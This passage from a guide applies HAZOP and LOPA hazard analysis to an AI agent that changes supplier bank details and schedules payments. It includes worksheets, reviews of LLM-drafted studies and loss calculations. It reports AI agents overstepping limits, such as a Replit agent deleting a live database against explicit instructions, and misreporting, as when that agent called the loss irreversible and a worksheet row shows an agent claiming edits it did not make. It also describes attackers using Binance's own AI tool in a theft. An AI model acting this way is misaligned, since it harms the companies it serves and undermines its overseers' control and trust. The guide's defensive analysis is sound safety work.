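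In Guiochet's results, most deviations did not lead to a recommendation. In a study of an industrial robot that moves boxes among workers, the analyst considered 2,196 deviations of messages. Only 87 seemed worth interpreting, and 36 of those led to a recommendation. On a different mobile robot, another analyst considered 1,397 deviations and made recommendations for 274. The difference may be due partly to the robots and partly to the analysts.

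However, a leader who removes a combination in advance decides alone that the deviation cannot happen or does not matter. The team should see the removed combinations before it begins, and any member should be able to restore one.

### A worksheet for changing bank details

Suppose the company already has three safeguards. The agent's instructions require it to compare the sender's address with the one on file. The supplier system logs every edit. At the end of each day the agent lists the changes it has made, and a clerk reads the list. These details and the worksheet are illustrative.

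| No. | Parameter and guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source, other than | The request comes from someone other than the supplier | A thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox | Payments go to the thief, up to $600,000 in the first month | Address check, which this request would pass | Clerk: phone the supplier on the number on file before the change |
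| 2 | Instruction, as well as | The request also asks for a new phone number | The thief expects the company to call | The company's calls reach the thief | Edit log | Administrator: remove the agent's access to contact details |
| 3 | Data read, other than | The agent takes the account number from the wrong part of the email | The email quotes an older message with a different account | Payments go to the wrong account | Clerk reads the list, but it shows the wrong number too | Engineer: replace emailed requests with a form |
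| 4 | Record, as well as | A second supplier's record changes too | Two suppliers share an accountant's email address | The second supplier's payments go to the first | Clerk reads the list | Administrator: allow one record per request |
| 5 | Record, no | The agent reports the change but does not make it | The tool returns an error that the agent reads as success | Payments go to a closed account, and the supplier waits for its money | None, since the list shows the change | Engineer: produce the list from the edit log |
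| 6 | Record, reverse | The agent puts the old account back | After an outage, it handles an old email after a newer one | As in row 5 | Edit log | Engineer: reject any request older than the last change |
| 7 | Repetitions, more | The agent makes the same change twice | The tool saves the change but sends no reply | The new account overwrites the stored copy of the old one | Edit log, if it keeps old values | Administrator: try to restore an old account from the log |
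| 8 | Timing, early | The agent makes the change before the date the supplier gave | The record has no field for a start date | The bank rejects the payment, and a sole trader cannot pay wages | None | Administrator: add a start date |
| 9 | Timing, before | The agent saves the new account before it checks the sender | The model chooses the order of its tool calls | A payment run sends money to an unchecked account | None | Administrator: make the system refuse an edit until the check is complete |
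| 10 | Report, no | The agent makes a change and leaves it off the list | The agent stops before it finishes the list | No clerk notices a wrong change | Edit log, which nobody reads | As in row 5 |

In rows 5 and 10, the clerk checks the agent's work by reading only a document that the agent wrote, so the check is not independent. Giving the clerk a list taken from the edit log would fix both rows with little effort.

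Row 2 matters only because the action in row 1 makes the company rely on a phone call, which makes the phone number worth stealing. Every action changes the design, so the team has to apply the guide words again to the revised step. IEC requires the completed study to match the final design intent.

Several rows end in the same loss, a payment to the wrong account. In Guiochet's studies, several guide words also led to the same hazards, and Guiochet sees no problem in this. Crawley thinks the repetition improves a team's chances of finding a hazard. If a team misses a hazard with probability $F$ at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it misses the hazard twice with probability $F^2$. A team that overlooks one hazard in five at each attempt would then miss only one in 25 after two attempts. The attempts aren't always independent, though. A team that doesn't know that agents retry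 their tool calls will overlook the hazard in row 7 however often it comes up.

### How the study goes wrong

Repeating the same loop dozens of times can bore a team. Crawley has seen mental fatigue set in within five minutes. The signs are slow answers and a sudden lack of constructive discussion, and Crawley recommends stopping at once when they appear, even halfway through a node. Feltoe suggests starting at 8 a.m., finishing by 3 p.m., and taking a break after the first hour and a half and then every hour. On that timetable, the nine hours estimated for the payments nodes would take about two days.

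Leaders cause some of the boredom. Crawley remembers chairmen of the 1980s who chanted each pair of words in staccato and applied every guide word, even where the result was meaningless. He now suggests asking real questions, such as what would happen if a particular pump stopped, and then what else could stop the flow. In the payments study, "source, other than" is a poor prompt by itself. It is better to ask what the agent would do with a request sent from the supplier's real mailbox the day after somebody stole the password.

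A bored team writes vague entries. A row that gives the cause as "agent error", the consequence as "financial loss" and the safeguard as "monitoring" could describe almost any step, and nobody can act on it. The recorder can prevent much of this. Feltoe wants a recorder who understands the discussion and is willing to slow the meeting down, and wants the minutes shown on a screen as they are written so that everyone can correct them.

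Safeguards that nobody has checked are harder to spot because they make the worksheet look better. A HAZOP team at Buncefield could have listed the switch above the alarms as a safeguard, and only somebody who inspected it would have noticed the missing padlock. Crawley describes a valve that was supposed to let oil drain from a refrigeration system. Its spring was too strong for the oil to open it, but the symbol on the drawing did not show the type of valve, so the team could not see the problem. Similarly, "the agent checks the sender's address" could mean the full address or only the display name, which anyone can fake. For each safeguard, the recorder should note who last tested it and when. If nobody has tested it, testing it becomes an action.

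Some designers block the discussion by explaining why each deviation cannot happen. Feltoe recommends telling them at the start that the team assumes the design works perfectly and will try to break it. The engineer who wrote the agent's instructions may need to hear this, especially if the agent has just done well in a demonstration.

Teams also skip start-up and exceptions, partly because most written design intents, according to IEC, cover only basic functions under normal conditions. A worksheet that lists only causes from ordinary days is a sign of this omission. Row 6 exists only because someone asked about the morning after an outage. Crawley recommends that the team also identify a safe position to retreat to after an upset. If the agent cannot confirm a request to change a supplier's account, holding that supplier's payments until a clerk has spoken to the supplier is safer than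 leaving the old account in place, provided someone watches the queue. The supplier may have closed the old account, or may be leaving it because of fraud.

Feltoe identifies two common faults, both of which begin before the meeting. Either the team has too little time, or the design hasn't been reviewed, so the team discusses how the process should work instead of looking for ways it could fail. If time is too short, Feltoe would study the most important parts properly and record what the team has left out. A careful worksheet that covers only bank details is more useful than a hurried one for the whole workflow.

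### Letting a language model draft the worksheet

The evidence so far is against relying on a language model to write the first draft of a worksheet, though many teams will want to use one because the work is tedious and a model can do it in minutes. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave one plant diagram and one standard prompt to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) and compared the drafts with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four drafts scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. HAZOP worksheets use a small, repetitive vocabulary, which may explain how a draft can resemble an expert's and still be mostly wrong.

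The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. A similar draft for a payments study would keep recommending training and reminders but seldom suggest a limit in the payment system. The drafts were very cheap, at $0.011 per worksheet for Llama. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34 per worksheet. Even at the top of the validity range, a reviewer would have to reject about 21 of those.

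Better prompts help somewhat. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to draft a study of a portable drinking water system, with several rounds of prompts, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and had experts review the results. They treat the model as a support for the early stages of hazard identification and still advise caution. In The Chemical Engineer's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, developers of a tool called HAZOP.AI report that a week of refining the prompts improved the output dramatically, but the tool always invented some details, such as a failure that was not credible.

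*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models more recent than those Lee and colleagues used, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4, on hazard analyses from the car industry. The analyses all concern one malfunction, a car that accelerates when it should not, and they do not use HAZOP. The models had to describe what could happen in a given traffic situation, say who was at risk, and rate the danger. Given three worked examples, they scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing the chain of events leading to the harm was 0.2.

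The models also rated the danger badly. The best one scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to each risk class. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of real risks wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer, stronger models may do better, but a team shouldn't assume that a draft is more reliable because its reasoning is written out.

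A draft may also make the reviewers worse. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that people who start from a model's list spend their time checking what is on it and look less for what is missing. Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and a model would find 65%. The engineer reviews the draft and can still add some of the missing 35%, but four effects multiply together. The draft narrows what seems relevant (0.8), checking it leaves less effort for exploring (0.3), the engineer drops some findings that the draft lacks (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule (0.6). The share of hazards found is then

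$$0.65 + 0.35 \times (0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6) \times 0.85 \approx 0.68$$

which is well below what the engineer would have found alone. Siddique estimates 84% if the model only formats the worksheet, 88% if people and model work separately and then combine their lists, and 90% if the people finish first and then ask the model for gaps.

Siddique chose these inputs for illustration and has not measured them. The comparison is uneven because the 88% assumes three engineers and the 68% assumes one. With three reviewers, the same formula gives about 73% for the draft, which is still below the figure for one engineer alone. Siddique also says that having the model draft first does no harm if the model finds 74% of the hazards, but the formula puts that threshold at about 84%. The calculation also ignores invented scenarios, which made up most of the drafts that Lee and colleagues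 examined and would take even more of the reviewers' time.

The argument for starting with people doesn't depend on the exact figures. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. If the team writes its own rows first and the model then produces a poor list, the team loses some time but keeps its own ideas.

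Software can also make the model's work more systematic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions. Ordinary code lists every combination the analysis must cover, and the model has to fill each one or justify leaving it empty. The same arrangement would work for the 88 combinations at a HAZOP node. It would prevent accidental gaps in the draft, but the entries could still be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues warn that tools without safeguards cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test, so their tool checks for both problems and logs each call to the model.

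After finishing its ten rows, the payments team could give a model the design intent, the access rights and the worksheet, and ask what is missing. This should preferably be a different model from the one that runs the agent, because a model that is vulnerable to a particular trick may also fail to list it. A clerk or engineer then has to find a believable cause for each suggestion before adding it to the worksheet.

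## Finding the worst credible error and deciding what the agent may do alone

The consequences on the worksheet for changing bank details range from a late payment to a theft of $600,000. Before the company spends money on protection, the team needs to find the worst credible error at each node. This is the most damaging mistake by the agent that the team considers possible if no safeguards are in place. The company then decides whether the agent should have the authority to make that mistake.

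### Rating a deviation without its safeguards

The team rates the severity of each deviation as though every check had failed, because otherwise it may count the same check twice. Suppose the engineer argues that the address check stops nine fraudulent requests in ten, so the team records a loss of $60,000 instead of $600,000. Under the company's table, the tolerable frequency rises from once in 100 years to once in 10. When the team later estimates how often the fraud would succeed, it divides by ten again for the same check, which makes the scenario look a hundred times more acceptable instead of ten.

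Four things determine the rating: the size of the loss, how many cases one mistake affects, how long it takes somebody to notice, and whether anyone can reverse it. The first three combine into a total,

$$L = c \times n \times t$$

where $c$ is the loss per case, $n$ is the number of cases a day and $t$ is the number of payment days before somebody stops the error. It is worth recording the factors as well as the total, because they call for different remedies. A limit on each payment reduces $c$, for example, but does nothing about $t$.

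The team estimates the time to detection by asking when somebody outside the company would complain if nobody inside checked. A supplier will ask about a missing payment but may say nothing about an extra one. For errors that no outsider would report, the team can use a year as a conventional maximum.

The total includes all money that wrongly leaves the company's account, even if the payment can be reversed. Reversibility does affect what the company should do about the error, but the team shouldn't assume a right to a refund. *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections murky when a consumer's agent gets a purchase wrong. A company's position depends on its contract with the bank, so the finance director should ask the bank about refunds before the study.

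Here are the ratings for one error at each of the payments agent's nodes, again with illustrative figures:

| Error | Loss per case | Cases from one mistake | Time until noticed | Total | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest supplier's monthly payment goes to a thief | $600,000 | 1 | About a month | $600,000 | Seldom, once the thief has moved the money |
| The nightly payment run goes out twice | $2,500 on average | 160 | Weeks | $400,000 | Mostly, through credit against later invoices |
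| A wrong matching rule accepts $20 too much on one invoice in four | $20 | 40 a day | Up to a year | $200,000 | In principle, through 10,000 small claims |

If the largest supplier took two months to complain, the thief would collect $1.2 million. In a duplicated run, all the money leaves at once, so slow detection makes it harder to recover but doesn't increase the loss.

The $400,000 is for an average night, but the worst credible error may happen when more invoices are waiting. After a three-day outage, paying the 480 waiting invoices twice would cost $1.2 million. That moves the error from the band the company tolerates once in 10 years to the one it tolerates once in 100 years.

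Duplicates are also common. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports an analysis of $240 billion in company payments over one year. Trustmi, which sells software that detects payment errors, found errors in $1 of every $48, and duplicate invoices and payments made up about half of the affected value. At that rate, a company paying $100 million a year would face about $2.1 million in errors, including roughly $1 million in duplicates. Trustmi has an interest in a high figure, and it stopped these payments before the money left. Still, the errors occurred at large organisations that already had order matching, approvals and duplicate checks, so duplicates are common enough to study.

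The matching rule is the easiest of the three to overlook. It costs $800 a day, and a clerk who saw one of the invoices might not bother to report it. After 63 payment days, or about three months, the loss passes $50,000 and is in the same band as an average duplicated run.

### What counts as credible

The agent's credential allows much worse errors than these, because it has no payment limit and lets the agent change account numbers. If the company keeps $3 million in its payment account (another illustrative figure), the agent could send all of it to a thief in one night. The team has to decide whether to treat this error as credible.

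One view is that any error the agent's permissions allow is credible. A tank can't hold more than its volume, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on a language model's mistakes. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success and can tailor attempts to a particular defence. They conclude that even unlikely risks may be unacceptable where an agent handles customer data or medical records.

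Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, provide a more general argument. The standard calculation of yearly risk is

$$R = \sum_i f_i c_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens in a year and $c_i$ is what it costs each time. The analyst therefore needs a complete list of events and a frequency for each. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt. An event that the analyst leaves out adds nothing to $R$, however expensive it would be.

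In the opposing view, teams should keep the plant practice of leaving out very rare events, such as an aircraft crashing into a tank. If teams had to protect against everything physically possible, no plant would pass. The payments agent would also fail at every node, because it can lose the $3 million by scheduling a payment, by changing bank details, or by matching a false invoice that it later pays. All three nodes would get the same rating, and the team would not know where to start. Companies also already accept a similar risk when they employ clerks, who could empty the account with the same password.

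This objection is reasonable, but it requires evidence that the error is rare. Suppose the error happens at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year. The chance of a year without one is $e^{-\lambda}$, which is about 5% when $\lambda = 3$. If the agent handles 40,000 invoices in a year without making the error, that rules out only a rate above three a year, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without the error.

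Companies could pool their records, and Gutfraind and Bier expect frequency estimates to become more useful as data accumulates. But companies that use the same model share its weaknesses, so criminals could use a newly discovered trick on all of them in the same week. The comparison with clerks has a similar problem. Companies have long experience of careless and dishonest clerks, which is why many require a second signature on large payments.

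The permissions view is therefore the better starting point. As in plant practice, the team can still drop an error that requires several unrelated misfortunes at once, such as a fraud on the same night that a fire destroys the supplier records. It should keep any error that needs only one mistake or one malicious email. That includes the $3 million payment, because a lost decimal point in an invoice for $30,000.00 would be enough to cause it.

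Every step then looks unacceptable because the agent's credential is so broad, which the company can change. If the payment system blocked any payment by the agent above $25,000 and capped its daily total at $350,000, the agent could misdirect at most $350,000 a day by scheduling payments. Both sides could accept that figure. The argument over what is credible matters most when an agent has broad access, so narrowing the access settles much of it.

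### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing them in plain language, deleted a live company database. The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, which counts 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies in it. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion happened during a freeze, when nobody should change the live system. SaaStr had told the agent to leave the system alone, including in eleven warnings in capital letters.

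The loss was so large because the agent had direct access to the live database. SaaStr had not realised that its application used one database for both testing and real data. A team rating this error beforehand might have dismissed it as too rare, since the agent had already done more than 100 hours of work on the project. If the team had looked at the agent's permissions, it would have rated the error as the loss of everything in the database.

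Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, recovered the lost data manually, according to Fortune, although the agent had reported that the loss was irreversible. A team should therefore base its reversibility rating on a trial recovery, never on the agent's account of what is possible.

Another company lost its backups along with its data, apparently in the incident that Chen and colleagues describe. Its founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took one command and nine seconds. The same permission covered the data and the backups, so a single mistake destroyed both.

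The payments agent has a similar weakness. The company relies on restoring a supplier's old account number, but the agent can edit any field in the supplier's record. If the old number is stored in one of those fields, the agent can erase it too, so the team should rate a wrong change as irreversible.

In the largest case, attackers used the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own AI tool in a theft of about $6.3 billion in October 2026. US agencies blamed a North Korean group, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. North Korea denies it, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 October, the attackers used the internal AI tool and an engineer's hijacked computer to gain control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they reached the service that authorises transfers from Binance's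 wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

The AI tool helped the attackers get closer to the money, but the amount they could take depended on what the authorising service would release. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the use of the victim's AI. He listed an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional elements. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, puts more of the blame on employees' use of AI to write software, because the trouble began when one of them tried to install an AI coding tool. That may explain how the attackers got in, but not why they could take billions.

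Early detection did not prevent the loss at Binance. Landymore reports that the company noticed the first intrusion in June and replaced the affected computer, but the attackers had already learned whom to target next. Once they could authorise transfers, a person would have had only minutes to react. The loss was partly reversible. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, according to Constantin. The FBI is unlikely to give a supplier's stolen payment that much attention.

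The news mostly covers dramatic cases, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. But they show that a team can't dismiss the loss of a whole database or account as not credible just because the agent was told to avoid it.

### Why removing authority comes first

For each thing that the agent can do, the company should consider five options in order:

1. Remove the authority.
2. Cap it.
3. Make the action reversible.
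4. Add independent safeguards.
5. Accept the risk that remains.

The argument for starting with removal comes from Trevor Kletz, the safety writer who named HAZOP. In a 1978 paper called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, he drew lessons from the 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. Engineers often controlled hazards by adding protective equipment, and Kletz wanted them to avoid the hazards where they could. Engineers call this approach inherent safety. A plant can keep less of a dangerous material on site, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or have a simpler design with fewer ways to go wrong.

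Much of this applies to agents. The company can give the agent access to fewer records, replace emailed requests with a form, have the agent write drafts instead of making changes, and disconnect tools it rarely uses.

Safeguards sometimes fail when the company needs them, so somebody has to keep testing them. Withholding a permission from the agent requires much less attention. It also protects against deviations that the HAZOP team never thought of, and an attacker can't persuade the agent to misuse a permission it doesn't have. Replit's response to the deletion followed this logic. SaaStr reports that Replit separated test databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the test databases by default, and that it also improved the tools for restoring data.

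The company has to remove the authority in the access settings, because an instruction leaves the agent's access intact. New Jersey requires some chemical plants to review inherently safer options, but it blurred a similar distinction by stretching its definition to include procedural controls. If the payments company counted "never change bank details without permission" as removing the authority, it would be relying on an instruction alone, as SaaStr did.

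It may also be enough to break up a dangerous combination of permissions. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can combine under one identity what decades of financial controls kept separate. Companies traditionally divide this work among employees so that no one can both invent a supplier and pay it. They can divide it among agents too, though the same trick may work on every agent that runs on the same model.

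### What removal costs

Removing authority makes the agent less useful, and how much less varies greatly from one node to another. If a clerk needs 15 minutes for each of the 300 yearly requests to change bank details, taking this authority away adds 75 hours of work a year, which is worth it to avoid a possible loss of $600,000. If clerks also had to do the scheduling, at two minutes for each of 40,000 invoices, they would spend over 1,300 hours a year on it, and the company would gain little from having the agent.

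Taking the task away from the agent also leaves part of the hazard in place, because suppliers still change banks and a thief can fool a clerk too. The company avoids the agent's errors, including those the agent could repeat across hundreds of records in a minute, but it still needs a good procedure for the clerk.

These choices are easiest to make early. A chemical company can easily choose a smaller tank while it is still designing the plant. Similarly, it is easier to leave a task with the accounts clerks than to hire new clerks after the agent has replaced them.

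### Capping, reversing and accepting

If the agent must keep an authority, a cap on it limits the damage from an error, whatever the cause. Gutfraind and Bier compare this robustness to the safety factor in an elevator or aircraft, which allows for loads the designers did not expect, so engineers don't have to predict exactly how people will use the system.

Suppose one invoice in a hundred is above $25,000. If the agent can't schedule those, clerks have to schedule one or two payments a day. Suppose the agent's remaining genuine payments total about $300,000 on an average day. With a daily cap of $350,000, a duplicated run could lose at most $50,000, compared with $400,000 before. But after a three-day outage, the agent would have $900,000 of payments waiting, and someone would be tempted to raise the cap just when duplicates are most likely. It would be safer to spread the backlog over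 several days, paying sole traders first.

A cap limits the harm only from the action it applies to. If the agent has saved a thief's account number as the largest supplier's, a clerk who schedules the $600,000 payment will send it to the thief, whatever the agent's own payment limit is. Limiting the agent to five changes of bank details a day wouldn't help either, because a single change is enough to divert the payment.

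The next option is to make the action reversible. The payment system could hold each run overnight so that a clerk could cancel a duplicate payment in the morning. A hold is useful only if somebody is likely to notice the error before the hold ends. It would do little about a false account number that nobody notices until the supplier complains a month later.

If the loss is still too large or too frequent, the company adds independent safeguards. For the matching rule, a clerk could check a sample of payments against the original orders each month. If the clerk spots the pattern, the loss stops at about $17,000, which the company tolerates once a year. The company can then accept the remaining risk, and the finance director should sign for it by name.

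Applied to the payments agent, the decisions might look like this:

| Authority | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read disputes and staff expenses | Remove | None, because the agent doesn't need them |
| Change contact details | Remove | Clerks make the changes |
| Change bank details | Remove, but let the agent draft the change | About 75 hours of clerks' time a year |
| Schedule payments | Cap at $25,000 each and $350,000 a day, and hold each run overnight | Clerks schedule large payments, and suppliers wait a day longer |
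| Match invoices | Keep, with a monthly check of a sample | A few hours a month |

Software outside the agent has to enforce these decisions. Doshi and colleagues propose a program that intercepts every tool call, blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones without confirmation, and sends ambiguous or high-stakes ones to a person to confirm. For the payments agent, the program could block edits to bank details, require a log entry after every payment, allow small payments for matched invoices, and send a supplier's first invoice to a clerk for confirmation.

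Doshi and colleagues accept that such rules reduce what an agent can do, though perhaps only modestly. They modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches systematically through possible sequences of actions up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the agent had no rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. This was a formal model of an agent with three tools, so rules might restrict an agent in a real accounts system more.

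The finance director may still want the agent to change bank details, perhaps because suppliers complain about waiting for a clerk. The $600,000 theft then stays on the worksheet, in a band of losses that the company tolerates at most once in 100 years. Before the agent goes live, the team has to estimate whether the safeguards can keep the theft that rare.

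## Calculating how much protection a scenario needs

A LOPA estimates whether the safeguards are enough to keep the $600,000 theft from happening more than once in 100 years, which is the company's limit. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is finding the numbers.

An analyst usually does a LOPA after the HAZOP, and only for a few scenarios. Bridges and colleagues expected companies to use it on 1% to 5% of the scenarios in a study, mainly those that confuse the team. Some of their clients insist on doing it for every scenario during the HAZOP meeting, which leaves the team less time to look for hazards.

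### The formula

The frequency of a loss is

$$f_{\text{loss}} = f_{\text{initiating}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \dots$$

where $f_{\text{initiating}}$ is how many times a year the initiating event happens. Each PFD, or probability of failure on demand, is the chance that one protection layer fails when the company needs it. The scenario has enough protection if $f_{\text{loss}}$ is no higher than the tolerable frequency.

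Only the first number is a frequency, and the others are probabilities, which have no units. Bridges and colleagues warn that analysts sometimes multiply two frequencies, which gives an answer in units of "per year squared". For example, an analyst might multiply six false requests a year by two outages a year of the system that checks them. The analyst first has to convert the outages into the fraction of time the system is down. If each outage lasts a day, the system is down for two days in 365, or about 0.5% of the time.

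Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* adds that the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. It also expresses a layer's value as a risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD, so a layer that fails one time in ten has a factor of 10.

### The bank-details fraud

These figures are illustrative. Suppose six of the 300 requests to change bank details each year are false, and the agent accepts 5% of false requests. That gives $6 \times 0.05 = 0.3$ initiating events a year, or about one every three years. The tolerable frequency is 0.01 a year. Since $0.3 / 0.01 = 30$, the protection layers together may fail at most once in every 30 initiating events.

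The company is considering two layers of protection. The bank compares the supplier's name with the name on the new account and blocks the payment if they differ. A clerk also phones the supplier on the number that was on file before the request arrived. Suppose each layer has a PFD of 0.1.

| Protection | Calculation | Thefts a year | Target of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.3, or once in 3 years | Missed |
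| Name check | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03, or once in 33 years | Missed |
| Name check and call-back | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.003, or once in 333 years | Met |

The agent's check of the sender's address against the one on file gets no credit, because the agent does the check itself and the 5% already accounts for the requests the check stops.

The bank's automatic name check gets a PFD as high as 0.1 because a PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including people. Bridges and colleagues describe several companies that examined their pressure relief valves. The valves were fairly reliable, but between 1% and 4% of the time, somebody had left a nearby isolation valve closed, which made the relief valve useless, even though the isolation valve was tagged as sealed open. The committee writing an industry guide therefore set the PFD at 0.1 until a site could prove that its own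 record was better or install something more reliable. The equivalent for the name check might be a type of payment that the bank doesn't check, or a clerk who clicks through the warnings. The company should keep the 0.1 until it has tested the whole arrangement.

### Factors that make a scenario look rarer

Some analysts also multiply by probabilities that don't come from safeguards. AIChE divides these into *enabling conditions*, which apply before the dangerous material escapes, and *conditional modifiers*, which generally apply afterwards. Typical modifiers are the probabilities that a vapour cloud ignites, that somebody is nearby, and that the person dies.

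It would be wrong for the payments company to use the chance that the bank recovers the money as a modifier, because the company's table of tolerable losses counts all the money that wrongly leaves its account, whether or not it comes back. Bridges and colleagues describe the same mistake in plants that classify accidents by the size of the leak. Those classes already allow for the chances of ignition and of people being present, so an analyst who multiplies by these chances counts them twice and underestimates the risk.

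Multiplying by the probability of an enabling condition can make a scenario look too unlikely if the condition is connected to the initiating event. In one example from Bridges and colleagues, a heated water pipe in Houston loses power once a year and can freeze only in cold weather, which lasts about a week a year. Multiplying by 0.02 for the cold weather gives too low a frequency, because the cold causes some of the power cuts. An analyst could make the same mistake in the fraud scenario. If the company owes more than $500,000 to only one supplier in 200, multiplying by 0.005 would be right only if thieves picked suppliers at random, and a thief who knows the business will pick the largest.

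A third shortcut is to count only failures that occur when they would be dangerous, but this leaves out earlier failures that nobody has noticed. When a chemical reaction can run away only during two critical hours of an eight-hour batch, a cooling failure before those hours can still cause a runaway if nobody has noticed it. Similarly, a false account number does harm only during the payment run, which might take ten minutes a night, but it will still be in the supplier's record when the run starts.

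Bridges and colleagues think it best to leave both kinds of factor out of LOPA, because analysts tend to add them when a result is too high. This is also good advice for analyzing an agent, since nobody has the records to check such factors.

### Why credits come in factors of ten

The inputs to a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) are too rough to support estimates finer than an order of magnitude. Bridges and colleagues say that any one figure in a LOPA could usually be ten times too high or too low. If a component's probability of failure on demand (PFD) ranges from 0.1 to 0.001 with an average of 0.008, they would write it as $10^{-2 \pm 1}$, because the data aren't precise enough to justify the 8.

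Analysts therefore often give each layer a whole number of credits, one for a PFD of 0.1 and two for 0.01, and add them up. The fraud scenario needs a risk reduction of 30, which is between one and two credits, so the company has to provide two.

Errors in the inputs may not cancel out. A company that is careless about testing one safeguard is probably careless about testing the others, so the true PFDs could all be worse than the estimates. The result of 0.003 is best treated as a range from once in 30 years to once in 3,000 years, and once in 30 years would miss the target.

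### Safeguards that the company needs every few weeks

LOPA suits the fraud scenario because the protection layers have to stop a theft only about once in three years. It is less suited to ordinary payment errors, which are more frequent. If the agent makes an error on one invoice in 2,000, it makes 20 errors a year across 40,000 invoices, and the company relies on its checks to catch each one.

Engineers distinguish these cases by how often a process needs a safeguard. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, explain the definitions in IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants:

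| Mode | When the safeguard acts | Frequency of loss, if there is no other layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | Once a year or less | Demands a year × PFD |
| High demand | More than once a year | The standard permits either formula |
| Continuous | All the time, as part of normal operation | How often the safeguard itself fails |

LOPA was designed for cases in the first row. For the second row, the standard doesn't specify how to choose between the formulas. Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary".

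The choice can change the answer a lot. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the PFD as an average over the time between tests. If a safeguard fails $\lambda$ times a year and is tested every $T$ years, each failure lasts half the interval on average, so the PFD is about $\lambda T / 2$. Bridges and colleagues consider a safeguard with a PFD of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. Multiplying demands by PFD gives 0.1 accidents a year. But the safeguard fails only $2 \times 0.01 / 1 = 0.02$ times a year, so they put the accident frequency at 0.02 a year.

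The two answers differ by a factor of five because about five demands arrive during the half year in which the layer is broken, and the first formula counts each as a separate accident. In a plant, the first accident, such as a tank overflowing, would usually reveal the problem, and somebody would fix the safeguard before the next demand.

In an accounts department, all five errors could get through before anyone noticed, so the company needs to know both how often a check breaks and how many errors get through each time. Suppose the check on the agent's payments silently stops working for one month in every ten years. It is then down 1/120 of the time, so on average $20 / 120 \approx 0.17$ errors a year get through, or one every six years. These errors would be clustered, with none for years and then one or two in the same month. If the average error costs $2,500, the bad month costs about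 $4,000, which is below the lowest band in the company's table. If nobody noticed the broken check for a whole year, 20 errors would cost $50,000, which the company tolerates only once in ten years.

This assumes that a working check catches everything. A relief valve that opens will relieve the pressure, but a check on an agent may work normally and still miss some errors. If it misses one in ten, two errors a year get through even if the check never breaks down. For many checks on agents, these misses will probably account for most of the PFD, and testing the check more often won't reduce them.

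Lundteigen and colleagues suggest treating a high-demand safeguard's own failure as the initiating event when there are further layers behind it. The payment check breaks once every 10 years on average. If a clerk's monthly sample of payments fails to reveal the problem one time in ten, the company would have a long run of unchecked payments about once in 100 years.

The frequency of demands also affects how often somebody has to test the safeguard. Lundteigen and colleagues work through the case of a valve that opens to release gas from a drum. The usual PFD calculation requires about four tests a year if there are two demands a year, and 36 if there are 20. They consider 36 tests unrealistic, partly because that much testing would wear out the equipment.

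Testing doesn't wear software out, so the payments company could test its check every morning with a deliberately wrong invoice. A breakdown would then last a day at most and let through about 0.08 errors. At one breakdown every ten years, that is 0.008 errors a year, or one every 125 years. However, the test only shows that the check can catch the kind of mistake in the test invoice.

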